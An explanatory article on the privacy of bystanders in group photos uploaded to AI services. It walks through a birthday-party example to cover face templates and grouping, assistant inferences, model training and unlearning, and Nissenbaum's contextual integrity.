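# Bystander consent when AI services take in shared photos of many people

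## Who counts as a bystander when a photo is uploaded to an AI service?

Bystander consent concerns what say people should have over photos of themselves that someone else uploads to an online service. The person who uploads a photo agrees to the service's terms. The other people in it usually agree to nothing, and many never learn of the upload. Researchers have studied the problem on social networks since at least 2009. AI services have made it more serious, because a company that once only stored and displayed a photo can now work out which faces belong to the same person, answer questions about the people in it, and train models on it. Regulators and courts have begun to rule on such uses under European data protection law and American state biometric data laws.

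Suppose a guest at a birthday party photographs eight other people and uploads the picture to a service that offers photo albums and an AI assistant. Five of the eight are friends who posed. The host was bent over the cake and did not notice the camera. Her eight-year-old daughter is in front, grinning at the camera, and a caterer is crossing the doorway behind them. The guest accepted the service's terms when she opened her account, but the service has not asked the other eight for consent.

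The guest is the uploader, the person who sends a photo to the service and accepts its terms. The other eight are bystanders, people visible in an uploaded photo who did not upload it and whose consent the service did not ask for. The caterer is also an incidental bystander, someone the photographer did not mean to picture. Suppose the caterer, the child and two of the friends have no account with the service. These non-users have no settings page on which to object to the photo, even if they hear about it.

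Computer scientists mostly do not call a friend who smiled at the camera a bystander. In *Automatically Detecting Bystanders in Photos to Reduce Privacy Risks* (2020), Hasan, Crandall and colleagues defined a bystander from the photographer's side, as someone who does not matter to the meaning of the photo, for instance because the camera caught them only by chance. By this definition, only the caterer in the party photo is a bystander. The host is a subject even though she never noticed the camera, much like the performer on stage in their own example. In *Everyone's Privacy Matters!* (2025), Niu, Qiu and colleagues objected that such a definition leaves out the privacy of the person in the picture, and instead defined bystanders as people who did not actively participate in the photo-taking. By their definition, the host is a bystander too.

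Both definitions suit software that picks out background faces, but not a question about consent to an upload. Niu and colleagues nearly concede this when they assume that people who pose have agreed to be photographed but not necessarily to have the photo posted. An AI service adds a further step, because a friend may like the photo, and like seeing it in a shared album, without ever having considered that a company might train a model on it. All eight people are in the same position on consent, though some would be much easier to ask than others.

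People in the caterer's situation are common in the pictures that people post. Niu and colleagues labelled the faces in 496 Twitter images by hand and counted 4,156, a little over eight per image. They classed 2,589 of them (62 percent) as bystanders under their own, narrower definition. A few crowd scenes could account for much of the total, so the typical picture probably has fewer faces. In May 2025 Google Photos held more than 9 trillion photos and videos for 1.5 billion monthly users, or about 6,000 each, according to PetaPixel's *Google Photos Turns 10, Now Hosts Over 9 Trillion Photos and Videos* (2025). If only one in a hundred showed somebody other than the account holder, that would still be 90 billion photos and videos.

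A single party photo gives a service one view of the caterer. A pooled upload holds photos from one or many uploaders together, so the service can compare the same face across them. The caterer works at other parties, where guests also upload pictures, so it matters a great deal to her whether a given service compares faces across accounts or only within one person's library. She is in no position to find out which it does.

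An AI service can use the party photo in three main ways. Personalization uses the guest's own library to tailor the assistant's answers, suggestions or generated images to her. Face recognition computes a list of numbers from each face and compares it with the lists from other faces, so that the service can sort a library by person or identify someone by name. Training uses the photo to adjust a model's parameters, which influences the model's behaviour for everyone.

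Live recording by smart glasses and home cameras raises a related question, because bystanders may not know that a camera is running. Hong (2026), in *'Feeding the beast'*, reported that an amended complaint against Meta now covers people whom its glasses recorded without their knowledge; Meta disputes the allegations. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) reports that people in physical spaces rarely have the settings that online users have.

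### Why the uploader's consent does not settle the matter

The guest can consent for herself, but her photo holds information about eight other people, and she transfers all of it when she agrees to the terms. Privacy researchers use the term interdependent privacy for cases like this, where one person's actions or data affect other people's privacy. Biczók and Chia coined the term in *Interdependent Privacy* (2013), a study of Facebook apps, which at the time could collect data about a user's friends with only the user's consent. Humbert, Trubert and Huguenin mapped 93 articles on the subject in *A Survey on Interdependent Privacy* (2019) and found four research communities working largely in isolation, under names such as collective, networked and multi-party privacy.

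Group photos are the clearest case because they show each person directly. A person's genome, by comparison, reveals something about a sister only by inference from what siblings tend to share. Humbert and colleagues therefore class photos as "multiple-subject" data and attribute most of the risk to disclosure of the picture itself. They add that a viewer can also infer a good deal from a photo, such as age, ethnicity or mood, and that two people appearing together reveals something about their relationship.

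Biczók and Chia modelled the decision as a game between two people who each choose whether to install an app. In the payoffs that Humbert and colleagues reproduce, a person who installs alone gets 5 and the other gets −3. If both install, each gets 4, and if neither does, each gets 0. Each person does better by installing, whatever the other does (4 rather than −3, or 5 rather than 0), so both install. The numbers are only an illustration, but in them one person's installation lowers the other's payoff by 1 if the other also uses the app (from 5 to 4) and by 3 if the other does not (from 0 to −3). Staying off the service therefore gives no protection, and it also means going without the benefits.

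The party is more lopsided, because eight of the nine people have no move to make. Suppose the guest gains 3 from having the photo in her album, and each of the others loses 0.5, a mild discomfort. The eight lose 4 between them. Set against the guest's gain, that leaves the nine worse off by 1. She uploads the photo all the same, since the only number she feels is the 3. Put generally, an uploader who gains *g* from a photo of *n* bystanders, each of whom loses *c*, will upload it whenever *g* is above zero, while the group comes out ahead only if

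*g* > *n* × *c*.

With a gain of 3 and a loss of 0.5 each, the group breaks even at six bystanders and loses from the seventh onward.

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. *Privacy self-management and the issue of privacy externalities* (de Brouwer, 2020) argues that people give up others' data as well as their own in exchange for some online services, so nobody can manage their privacy alone. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2019) makes a similar point from a legal perspective, tracing how much an observer can learn about a person from others' disclosures through social ties, similarities and differences.

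An uploader who cared about her friends might keep this photo to herself, but only if she counted their losses at more than three quarters of her own, since 0.75 × 4 = 3. Research by Pu and Grossklags, publicized by Penn State, suggests that many people care much less than that. People on a social network valued one friend's information at less than three cents when an app didn't need it, and at less than one cent when it did. They also valued their own information above that of all their friends combined, and the average user had more than 300 friends. Those estimates concern app permissions, and people may give more thought to a friend's face than to a friend's profile data. Hasan and colleagues cite photographers who delete pictures with bystanders in them. But an uploader also needs some idea of where the photo is going, and a phone that backs up its camera roll automatically will have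 sent it before she has thought about anyone in it.

Some bystanders like being in the album, which is a fair objection to the arithmetic. If the five friends each gain 0.5 and only the host, the child and the caterer each lose 0.5, the total comes to 3 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 4, and the upload looks like a good thing to someone who judges by total welfare. But the host has still lost something through a decision she had no part in, and a consent requirement would protect her whatever the total. Much of the disagreement about bystanders is over whether that protection is worth giving up a picture that six people enjoy, and the answer probably depends on what the service does with the picture. The guest's gain of 3 comes from the album. She gains almost nothing when a model trains on her photo, so an argument that her benefit justifies the upload doesn't apply to training.

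The assistant can also pass the photo on. Suppose the guest tells it to send her colleagues something nice from Saturday. She has not mentioned the host or the caterer, so the assistant has to work out that the request affects them. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 97 synthetic scenarios of this sort, involving data such as group photos, contact lists and shared calendars. Six models scored above 90 percent at judging whether the data belonged to several people. Seven scored below 74 percent at identifying the secondary subjects, the other people whose information the sharing would expose, and five scored below 77 percent at judging whether it was appropriate to share. These were open models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. The right answer on sharing was also always no, so a model that objected to everything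 would have scored perfectly on that question.

### Why asking everyone is hard

The guest could ask the other eight people for consent. She is better placed to do this than the service, since she knows the host and the five friends and could send them all one message. But she probably does not know the caterer's name, and she would need to explain what the service does with faces, which she may not know. Hasan and colleagues call consent from everyone in a photo infeasible in crowded places, and a birthday party poses a smaller version of the same problem.

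A young child's own agreement is not enough. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's consumer privacy law requires a parent or guardian to consent for a child under 13, and that this consent is harder to collect in practice than on paper. At a party, the child's parent may be in the room, but someone who uploads a photo of a school play may not know whose children are on the stage.

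Non-users are hard to reach for a different reason, since they have no account through which a company could notify them. Niu and colleagues observe that social networks have dealt only with conflicts between uploaders and their friends who appear in the photo, and have ignored people with no connection to the uploader, including those without accounts. Even people with accounts often find out late. Humbert and colleagues describe a survey of 414 people in which 52 percent had learned by chance of shared photos that showed them.

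Consent also depends on when it was given. A friend who agreed to the album in 2019 did not agree to an assistant that the company launched years later. Kyi and colleagues argue that consent notices work only at the moment they appear, and fail both for data a company already holds and for later reuse such as training generative AI. They propose that a randomly chosen panel of affected people deliberate and decide on everyone's behalf. Companies would then not have to find each bystander, but the host would have no veto over the use of her own face, and the proposal has not been put into practice.

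The service does not know who the eight are unless somebody labels them, and labels are sparse. In a study of 128 Facebook users that Humbert and colleagues summarize, three quarters of the photos contained at least two distinguishable faces, while more than 87 percent carried only one tag. Olteanu, Huguenin and colleagues stress in *Consensual and Privacy-Preserving Sharing of Multi-Subject and Interdependent Data* that finding and contacting the people in a photo is itself a privacy problem. For example, Facebook's tag review lets a user remove a tag, but by then Facebook knows that the user is probably in the picture. The problem is worse for the caterer, because the service would have to recognize her face before it could ask whether she minds face recognition.

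## What does the service do with the faces in the photo?

Photo apps already recognize faces routinely. With face grouping, the guest can tap the host's face and see every picture she appears in. Apple's Photos app, which comes installed on every iPhone, is unusually well documented. Apple published an account of its methods for engineers in 2021, and an Illinois lawsuit over the app's People album has since added detail. On September 30, 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel ruled that most of the suit could proceed. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that her order describes the technology more fully than Apple has in public.

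### From a photo to a named group

The app first runs every photo in the library through a neural network that finds faces and upper bodies and draws a box around each. In the party photo, the network would probably find all eight people, including the host, whose face is turned down towards the cake but whose shoulders are visible. The guest cares about the host and not the caterer, but the network has no information about this, so it processes them the same way.

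The software then cuts out each boxed area, producing one small image of each face and another of each torso. Facebook's former Tag Suggestions feature, which proposed names for the people in a user's photos, also tried to centre each face, turn it to the front and scale it to a standard size. If this failed, the feature did not process the face any further, according to *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Nelson, 2024), a federal appeals court's opinion on the feature.

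Next, another neural network turns each face crop into a face template, which is a list of numbers. Apple's list has 128 numbers, according to Rijo, but the length varies between products. The open-source photo app PhotoPrism used 512 in an earlier version and now prefers a model that produces 128 for new libraries, according to its *Face Recognition* documentation. No single number represents a recognizable feature such as the width of a nose. Engineers train the network on pictures of many people, adjusting it until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

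Templates take little computation to make and little space to store. Apple reported taking under 4 milliseconds per face on 2021 iPhones, so 2,000 faces would take less than eight seconds. If each number takes up four bytes, a 128-number template is 512 bytes, and 2,000 templates are about a megabyte, which is less than many single phone photos. A company therefore saves almost no computation or storage by leaving strangers out.

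To decide whether two templates belong to the same person, the software measures how close they are. A common measure is cosine similarity. If each list has been scaled to length one, the software multiplies the lists together number by number and adds up the results. Suppose a template had three numbers instead of 128, and the host's came out as (0.6, 0.8, 0) in a beach photo and (0.8, 0.6, 0) in a graduation photo. Their similarity is

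0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

If the caterer's template is (0, 0.6, 0.8), her similarity to the host on the beach is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would link the two pictures of the host and leave the caterer out. Engineers choose the threshold. Apple described tuning its thresholds, which apply to distances between templates, but did not publish the values.

Apple forms its groups in two passes, usually overnight while the phone is charging. The first pass joins only very close matches, because the software never separates pictures it has joined. This pass also compares upper bodies, but only among photos taken at about the same time and place, where people are likely to be wearing the same clothes. The app could recognize the host at the cake this way, because her dress matches the one in a picture taken ten minutes earlier that shows her face. The second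 pass uses only faces to merge the small groups from different occasions into larger ones.

The caterer appears in one photo, so the app puts her in a small group of her own. She would not get an entry in Apple's People album, which includes only people who appear often in the library. But the app has still computed a template for her, unless it rejected the picture of her as too poor to use. If the guest hires the same firm again, the app can match later photos of her to that template. PhotoPrism's earlier version grouped faces with DBSCAN, which starts a group only where several templates lie close together and leaves isolated faces ungrouped.

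The faces in the library have no names until the uploader adds them. Rosenstengel described Apple's templates in an earlier order, which Cities 92.9 quotes, as lists that uniquely identify images of faces without attaching a name to them. When the guest types "Anna" under one picture of the host, the app applies the name to every picture in the group and to new photos that match. The name also syncs to the guest's other devices, according to Apple's *Photos & Privacy*. The app doesn't notify Anna when the guest names her, when it matches new photos to her, or when her name syncs.

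### How errors grow with the size of the library

A threshold that works for one family's photos can fail badly on a larger collection, because the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of faces. A library of *n* faces contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so one with 2,000 faces has 1,999,000. If one in 100,000 pairs of different people passes the threshold by mistake, comparing every pair would produce about 20 false links.

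If a service pools five such libraries, it holds 10,000 faces and nearly 50 million pairs, and the same threshold produces about 500 false links. Grouping the five libraries separately would produce about 100. The additional 400 all join faces from two different uploaders' photos. A stricter threshold that wrongly links only one pair in 500,000 would bring the total back down to about 100, but the service would then miss more matches between pictures of the same person.

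The rate of one in 100,000 is an assumed average. Family albums are full of relatives, who look more alike than strangers do, so the error rate in a real library could be higher. Error rates can also differ by age, gender and skin tone. Apple reported that its training method narrowed the gap between the groups its model handled best and worst.

The damage from a false link depends on the rule for merging groups. If one link were enough to merge two groups, a single mistaken match between the caterer and a friend of the guest would put all of their pictures in one group. Apple's second pass uses the median distance between the members of two groups. A group of 20 pictures and a group of 30 have 600 pairs between them, so one pair that happens to look alike barely changes the median.

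Correct links between photos may matter more to the caterer than false ones. Suppose she appears once in each of three of the five libraries. If the service groups the faces in each library separately, it can't connect her photos, but if it pools the libraries, it can connect all three. Phone photos usually record a time and often a place, so the linked photos could then be used to work out where she was on three evenings, which no single uploader revealed.

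Facebook's Tag Suggestions compared each new face only with the stored templates of people who were connected to the uploader and had switched on face recognition. At a false-match rate of one in 100,000, checking a face against 300 connections would give a false match about three times in a thousand, while checking it against a billion templates would give about 10,000 false matches. The limit made the feature more accurate, and it also prevented a stranger from looking up the caterer by uploading a photo.

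### What Facebook and Apple kept

Facebook called the list of numbers it computed from a newly uploaded face a "face signature" and used "face template" for the stored record of a user's face. Both are face templates in the general sense, but according to Nelson, Facebook deleted the signature immediately after the comparison, whether or not it had found a match, so a signature existed for only a tiny fraction of a second. Facebook stored templates only for its own users.

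The plaintiff in that case, Clayton Zellmer, had never used Facebook, but his friends had posted photos of him. Nobody disputed that Facebook had computed his face signature. The court held that a signature could not identify anyone, partly because not even Facebook could work backwards from the numbers to facts about the person. For somebody in Zellmer's position, Facebook measured the face, compared the result with the faces of the uploader's friends and deleted the measurement. But the photo stayed on Facebook's servers, so the company could have computed a new signature from it at any time while the feature was running. Facebook announced in November 2021 that it was shutting the system down and would delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

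Apple's templates have to last longer because the app compares new photos with old ones and regroups the library from time to time. The software computes them on the uploader's device. Apple presents this as a privacy protection, and it is one, because a template that never leaves a guest's phone cannot be matched with templates on other guests' phones. The photos of the caterer from the three evenings therefore stay unlinked.

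It is less clear that the templates stay on the phone. The plaintiffs allege that Apple has begun storing them on its own servers for some accounts. The definition of this group, reproduced in 9to5Mac's *Judge greenlights multi-billion-dollar class action over Apple Photos' face recognition*, covers people who had devices running iOS 17.6 or an equivalent system, at least 10 gigabytes of iCloud storage and at least 5,000 photos and videos in their iCloud library at some time since March 25, 2025. Cult of Mac's *Apple Photos lawsuit over facial recognition data can move forward* estimates that this could be 2.6 million people in Illinois. Apple replies that it has no access to the templates and that nobody could use them to re-create a face.

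According to Rijo, Rosenstengel's September order held that end-to-end encryption does not stop Apple from controlling data it syncs to its servers, because Apple can still lock, move or delete data it cannot read. Whether Apple also controls templates that remain on people's devices is a question for trial. Encrypted templates on a server are much less useful to Apple than readable ones, and nothing in reporting on the case suggests that Apple compares faces across accounts. But if the caterer's template is on a server, its protection depends on how Apple has set up its encryption, and she cannot check that.

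According to the same order, nobody disputes that Apple never published a written retention and deletion policy for face recognition in Photos. A template presumably lasts at least as long as the photo stays in the library, which could be decades for a backed-up party photo.

### Answering questions from the photo library

After sorting a library by person, the service can use it for more than albums. Apple's 2021 article describes a record, kept on the device, of important groups of people, frequent places, past trips and when the user last photographed a given person. The app uses this record to make short videos called Memories. The guest might get a video of herself and Anna over the years. To make it, the software has to work out that Anna matters to the guest, which is a fact about both of them.

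An assistant that can read images goes much further. Suppose the guest asks what thank-you present to give Saturday's host. The service typically first searches her library by date, place, face group or a text description of each picture. It then passes a handful of photos and the question to a model, which uses them together to generate an answer. Anna may get a better present, but the guest gets most of the benefit. This kind of personalization doesn't change the model's parameters.

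A service can use a face template only to work out whether two pictures show the same person. A model that reads images can use everything else in the frame. It might infer from the candles that Anna has just turned 40, from the child's sweatshirt which school the child goes to, and from the lettering on the caterer's apron where the caterer works. Nobody at the party told the service any of these things, and the guest may not have noticed them. Some of these inferences will be wrong. For example, the candles might have been for someone else's birthday. The guest can correct a mistake if she spots it, but Anna doesn't know the service has inferred anything about her.

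Face groups make such inferences stronger because the assistant can combine photos. One picture of Anna with a glass of water reveals little. Forty pictures over two years might show that she stopped drinking, or that a man who used to stand next to her no longer does. The guest could work this out by scrolling through her own library, but an assistant can do it in seconds, even when answering a question that isn't about Anna.

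The photos stay where they were. Depending on its design, the service may also keep an index of descriptions and face templates, a log of the conversation, and sometimes a saved note such as "Anna has a daughter of eight". If the guest deletes the party photo, the service can fairly easily delete the index entries that came from it, because they are linked to that photo. The conversation log and the note are harder to delete because they are now separate pieces of text about Anna.

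Information from photos used for personalization can also enter training data through the conversation. A company can truthfully promise not to train on people's photo libraries while training on their chats, and a chat may contain the assistant's description of the caterer or a photo that the guest attached. So it is worth checking whether a promise about training covers only the stored library or also everything the assistant produces from it.

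### Training a model on the photo

To train on the party photo, a company first copies it into a dataset, usually with a caption or other text. Software converts the image into numbers and gives the model something to predict. An image generator might have to recover the picture from a version covered in random noise, while a model that answers questions might have to predict the caption word by word. The software measures the error in the prediction and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this for millions or billions of images.

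Most photos influence the finished model only slightly. One may teach it a little more about what birthday cakes look like, for example, but the model does not store the photo as a file. Models do memorize some images closely enough to reproduce them, however. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues tested this in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They took 350,000 of the most often repeated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and had the model produce 500 pictures from each image's caption. The model produced near-copies of about a hundred training images, and more than half of the copied images were photographs of a recognizable person.

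That is roughly one in 3,500, and the rate for ordinary photos should be far lower, because the team picked the images most likely to be memorized. Repetition was the main risk factor, and a party photo can easily be repeated. If the guest sends it to her five friends and all six back up their phones to the same service, the service holds six copies. A company that trained on them without removing duplicates would show the model the same caterer six times. Rare pictures carry some risk as well. The researchers tried to extract 500 unusual images from Imagen, a Google model, and recovered three that each appeared only once in the training data.

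A model can also retain something about a photo without reproducing it. *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) studied models that learn to match images with captions. It compared a model trained on a given image with one that was not, and tested how well each could be used to identify the objects in the picture from its caption alone. The model trained on the image did better than the caption could explain. Identifying objects is some way from recovering a face, and the caterer's chance of appearing in a stranger's generated image is probably very small, so her stronger complaint is that the company used her picture at all.

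Companies have alternatives to training on photos that users upload, as face recognition shows. Apple trained its face recognition model by assigning each person in the training data an anchor, a list of numbers that works as the centre of that person's templates, and pulling pictures of the person towards it. The software therefore held a record for each individual during training. But some of the most effective data came from paid participants around the world, whom Apple could ask for consent. Paying participants is slower and more expensive than using uploads, and a general assistant needs a much wider range of pictures than a face model does, so the approach may not carry over completely.

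### Why it is hard to take a photo back out

Suppose the caterer learns that a company has trained a model on the party photo and asks it to undo this. The company can delete the photo from its dataset so that no future model trains on it. Removing the photo's influence from the existing model is harder, because that influence is spread over a huge number of parameters that other photos also shaped. The only sure way is to train the model again without the photo, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model, so a company is unlikely to do it for one caterer.

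Researchers call the search for cheaper methods machine unlearning. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed an exact one in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The company divides its training data into separate portions, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. If it has 20 portions and the photo is in one of them, it retrains only that model, at about a twentieth of the cost. But the caterer works at a lot of parties. If 30 photos of her are scattered at random over the 20 portions, they will fall into about 16 of them on average, since

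20 × (1 − (19/20)^30) ≈ 15.7,

and most of the saving is gone. The company could avoid this by putting all her photos in the same portion, but then it would have to recognize her face in advance. Large generative models are also not normally built as a combination of separately trained parts, because each part would see too little data.

Approximate methods leave the model in one piece and adjust its parameters, for instance by training it to do badly on the material it should forget while keeping up its performance on everything else. These methods need little enough computation to be practical, but it is hard to tell whether the model has lost the material or merely stopped producing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on language models. Where the methods also tried to preserve general usefulness, the models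 still held on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. That figure rose to 83 percent after the researchers rounded the parameters to lower precision, a routine step that reduces the computing resources a model needs. The tests used text, so they are only indirect evidence about photos, but the forgetting failed because the methods had changed the parameters so little, and that could happen in any kind of model.

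A company can also filter the model's output to block requests for a named person or images too close to a known photo. Filters are quick to add and easy to check, and they leave the model unchanged. None of these methods affects copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. They also all require the company to find the caterer's photos first, probably by searching with a template she would have to provide.

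| Use | What the service computes | Where it is kept | Who benefits | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A template for each detected face, then groups and names | On the uploader's device, on the company's servers, or (for Facebook's face signatures) nowhere after the comparison | The uploader, and the company through a better product | Mostly yes. The company can delete templates and groups, but can compute them again while it has the photo |
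| Personalization | Descriptions, inferences and answers drawn from the library | In the search index, the conversation log and any saved notes | Mainly the uploader, sometimes the people in the photos | Partly. Index entries are easy to trace to a photo, conversations and notes much less so |
| Training | Small changes to the model's parameters | In every copy of the model, and in the training dataset | The company and all users of the model, the uploader hardly at all | Not reliably, short of training the model again without the photo |

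## Which uses break the norms under which the photo was shared?

People at a party expect guests to send photos to the friends who posed, and nobody minds. A caterer in the background would probably mind if a company used the photos to work out where she was on three evenings. Nobody asked her in either case, so consent alone doesn't explain the difference. Many scholars in law and computer science explain it with contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist now at Cornell Tech, proposed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in a 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*.

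### Five parameters and two tests

Nissenbaum observes that people want some information about themselves to be shared. Patients tell a doctor things they would not tell an employer, and they expect the doctor to pass some of it to a specialist. People object when information is shared inappropriately. Whether sharing is appropriate depends on the setting, which she calls a context. Health care, education and friendship are contexts, each with its own roles, purposes and norms.

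A norm about personal information has five parameters. The subject is the person the information is about, the sender passes it on, and the recipient gets it. The type of information might be a diagnosis, a salary or a picture of someone bent over a cake. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality. The 2010 book lists others, including reciprocity, need, compulsion and sale, according to excerpts collected by Internet2, a networking consortium of American universities.

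Leaving out a parameter can make two very different flows look the same. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives the example of a video camera in a public place. People on the street can look back at a passer-by, but they can't see who is watching through the camera. The flow is therefore no longer reciprocal, even if, as the camera's defenders point out, any passer-by could see the same people. She also contrasts ten people who each see the contents of a shopper's cart once with one party that records all ten trips. The caterer is in the shopper's position when a service links her pictures from several parties.

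The first test compares a new flow with the norms that already govern the context. If the flow departs from them in any parameter, Nissenbaum calls it a prima facie violation, meaning there is a presumption against it. *Contextual Integrity*, her 2025 lecture slides, still defines privacy as conformity with entrenched norms, though only as a first approximation.

In the second test, a defender of the new flow can overcome the presumption by showing that it is morally better than the old practice. In Nissenbaum's 2019 version, an evaluator considers who gains and who loses, then wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purposes of the context itself. For example, doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials, whether or not the patient agrees. This breaks the norm of confidentiality, but Nissenbaum accepts it because it promotes health, which is the purpose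 of health care. An employer who wants to screen out sick applicants also has an interest in medical records, but patients who feared such screening might lie to their doctors or stay away, which would defeat that purpose.

### The party photo under both tests

The norms for party photos are unwritten, but a plausible version is that the guest may show the picture to people who know the others in it, will take it down if one of them objects, and will not sell it. Most people know that phones back up photos automatically, so storage on a company's servers counts as normal in the table below, provided the company does nothing else with the picture.

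| Flow | Parameters that change | Does the second test justify it? | Case for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guest sends the photo to the people at the party | None | It needs no justification | Very weak, unless someone asked her not to take or share pictures |
| The guest's phone groups the faces, and the templates stay on the phone | Type of information: loose pictures become a sorted record of who appears and when | Mostly. The guest finds pictures of her friends more easily, and nobody else learns anything | Weak, but stronger if the company can read the templates |
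| An online assistant answers the guest's question about Anna, the host | Recipient: the company's model processes the pictures. Type: a picture becomes a claim about Anna. Transmission principle: Anna no longer chooses what to tell | It depends on the question. Choosing a present for her is easy to defend, and checking whether she still drinks is not | Moderate |
| A service matches the caterer's face across many accounts | All five. She becomes the subject of a search, many uploaders act as senders at once, the company receives a record of her movements, and she can't see who is looking | Only for an urgent and limited purpose | Very strong |
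| A company trains a general model on the photo | Recipient: the model's developers and, if it memorizes the picture, its users. Transmission principle: a favour between friends becomes material for a product | Disputed. Many people may benefit a little, but the people in the photo get almost nothing in particular | Fairly strong |

Face grouping mainly changes what the guest can do with the pictures, since she already had them all, and the five parameters do not cover use. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator, the computer scientist Anupam Datta, urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, and that by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. One reason was corporate takeovers, which let a company acquire data that the previous holder could not lawfully have sent it.

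Training raises a more serious form of the same problem. If the company that stores the guest's album also builds the model, the photo may never leave its servers, and the company can argue that it has no new recipient. A critic can answer that the transmission principle has changed, because the guest handed the photo over for safekeeping, but the company could dispute that by pointing to its terms of service. A parameter for use makes it much harder to deny that anything has changed.

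The assistant's case depends on inference. Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold data does not extend to whatever a company works out from it, though companies often assume it does. She cites Target, the American retailer, which analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Shoppers who accepted that the store knew what they had bought were still shocked that it knew about a pregnancy. Similarly, Anna's friends may casually share forty party pictures, but she tells only the people she chooses that she has stopped drinking. A new answer about her drinking has to meet the norms for that kind of fact, however freely the pictures circulated.

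Nissenbaum adds that what can be inferred from data may justify tighter limits on the data itself. Americans once gave out their Social Security numbers fairly freely, and calls to restrict the numbers succeeded only after people saw how thieves used them for fraud.

Nissenbaum uses the term data primitives for raw signals that mean nothing to the people they come from, including bodily features converted into mathematical templates, such as face templates. She concedes that contextual integrity struggles with these because people have no norms about lists of 128 numbers. But people do have norms about recognizing a stranger or recording where she has been, which is a reason to judge a template by the matches it makes possible. Apple replied in the Illinois suit that nobody could use its templates to re-create a face, but this is of limited comfort to the caterer because a match is a greater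 threat than a re-created face.

### Consent as one condition among several

In Nissenbaum's theory, consent is one transmission principle among many. Some norms require it and others don't. The friends would find it odd if the guest asked them to sign something before she sent them the photo. A rule that required everyone's agreement would also be much stricter than ordinary life. Suppose each of the eight bystanders would agree nine times out of ten, independently of the others. The chance that all eight would agree is

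0.9^8 ≈ 0.43,

so more than half of such photos would never leave the guest's phone, even though nearly everyone in them was happy to share.

A norm that requires consent also specifies whose consent is needed. Usually it is the subject's. A parent consents for a young child, because parents have a recognized role in looking after their children's interests. The guest has no such role towards Anna, and still less towards the caterer. When the guest accepts the service's terms, she consents as the sender. If the sender's consent were enough, promises of confidentiality would give no protection, because a friend who repeats a secret always consents to repeating it.

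Some early Facebook apps took data about a user's friends with only the user's consent. *Contextual gaps*, an analysis of Facebook based on Nissenbaum's theory, concludes that this "clearly violates standard norms of information flow." The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica later obtained Facebook data without the consent of the people concerned. Nissenbaum observes that the public was angry about both the missing consent and who had received the data. So getting more people's consent may not be enough to fix a flow that breaks the norms.

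Anna's own consent might not settle the matter either. In a 2011 essay, Nissenbaum cited ample evidence that people do not read privacy policies, and do not understand them when they do. She called for norms that limit what websites may collect and with whom they may share it. In 2019 she added that a person can't really choose something without understanding it, and most people don't understand face templates. On this view, whether consent matters depends on the context, and consent can't make every flow of information appropriate.

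### What would justify a flow without consent

Suppose a fire breaks out at a hall where the caterer is working, and investigators compare faces across the guests' photos to find out who was inside. Nobody in the photos has agreed to this, and this kind of matching gets the worst verdict in the table. It fails the first test but would be justified under the second, because the people in the photos stand to gain the most and the alternatives are slower. If the investigators then kept the face templates to help shops look for thieves, they would need a separate justification.

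The example suggests that a company would have to show that the benefit reaches the people in the photos, or serves the purposes for which they shared the occasion. It would also have to show that it gives the information to no more people, and keeps it no longer, than the purpose requires, and that it has no less intrusive way to get the same result. Nissenbaum argues for adjusting a flow's recipients and conditions instead of simply allowing or banning it, though she does not offer these requirements as a checklist. She also puts the burden of proof on whoever processes the data, and asks for practices that hold no unpleasant surprises.

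Training on the party photo does badly by this standard, even though a general model may help millions of people and the training probably does Anna very little harm. The training does nothing for the friendships that the party was for, and nobody can reliably remove her picture from the model afterward. Companies can also get many of the pictures they need from people they pay, as Apple did for some of its face data. Removing the faces before training would be easier to justify, because it changes the type of information and leaves out much of what the bystanders are likely to object to.

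### Objections to relying on existing norms

Some new uses may not have norms yet. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, objects to how defenders of contextual integrity (CI) fill this gap with norms from an older context. In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum compared web search with a public library, whose staff keep borrowing records confidential, and concluded that search companies should do the same. Prégent points out that newspapers and magazines are also public stores of information, and that their norm is open access. Someone who compared search with these instead could approve of what the search companies did.

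With photos, too, each side can choose a comparison that suits it. A critic of training might compare a photo service to a film-developing shop, whose staff returned the prints and were not supposed to keep copies. The company might compare it to a newspaper's picture archive, where editors store and license photos without asking the people in the background. Prégent argues that borrowing norms from other contexts contradicts the logic of contextual integrity, because norms get their authority from the context that shaped them. She concludes that when a technology upends a context's norms and values, the theory can assess it only in retrospect.

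Nissenbaum had partly answered this in 2019. She wrote that an evaluator who can't find a precursor can still describe the flow in the five parameters and go straight to the second test, and that rival theories that depend on social norms are no better off. That keeps the theory usable, but without an established norm there is no presumption against the new flow, and the whole judgment rests on the second test, which people dispute most. Much of the objection doesn't apply to the party photo, though. The photo comes out of a friendship, which has plenty of norms, and Prégent accepts that the theory can judge a new technology inside an established context. An evaluator doesn't need a norm about AI training to see that the photo has gone somewhere the friends did not expect, but without such a norm it is harder to say how much that matters.

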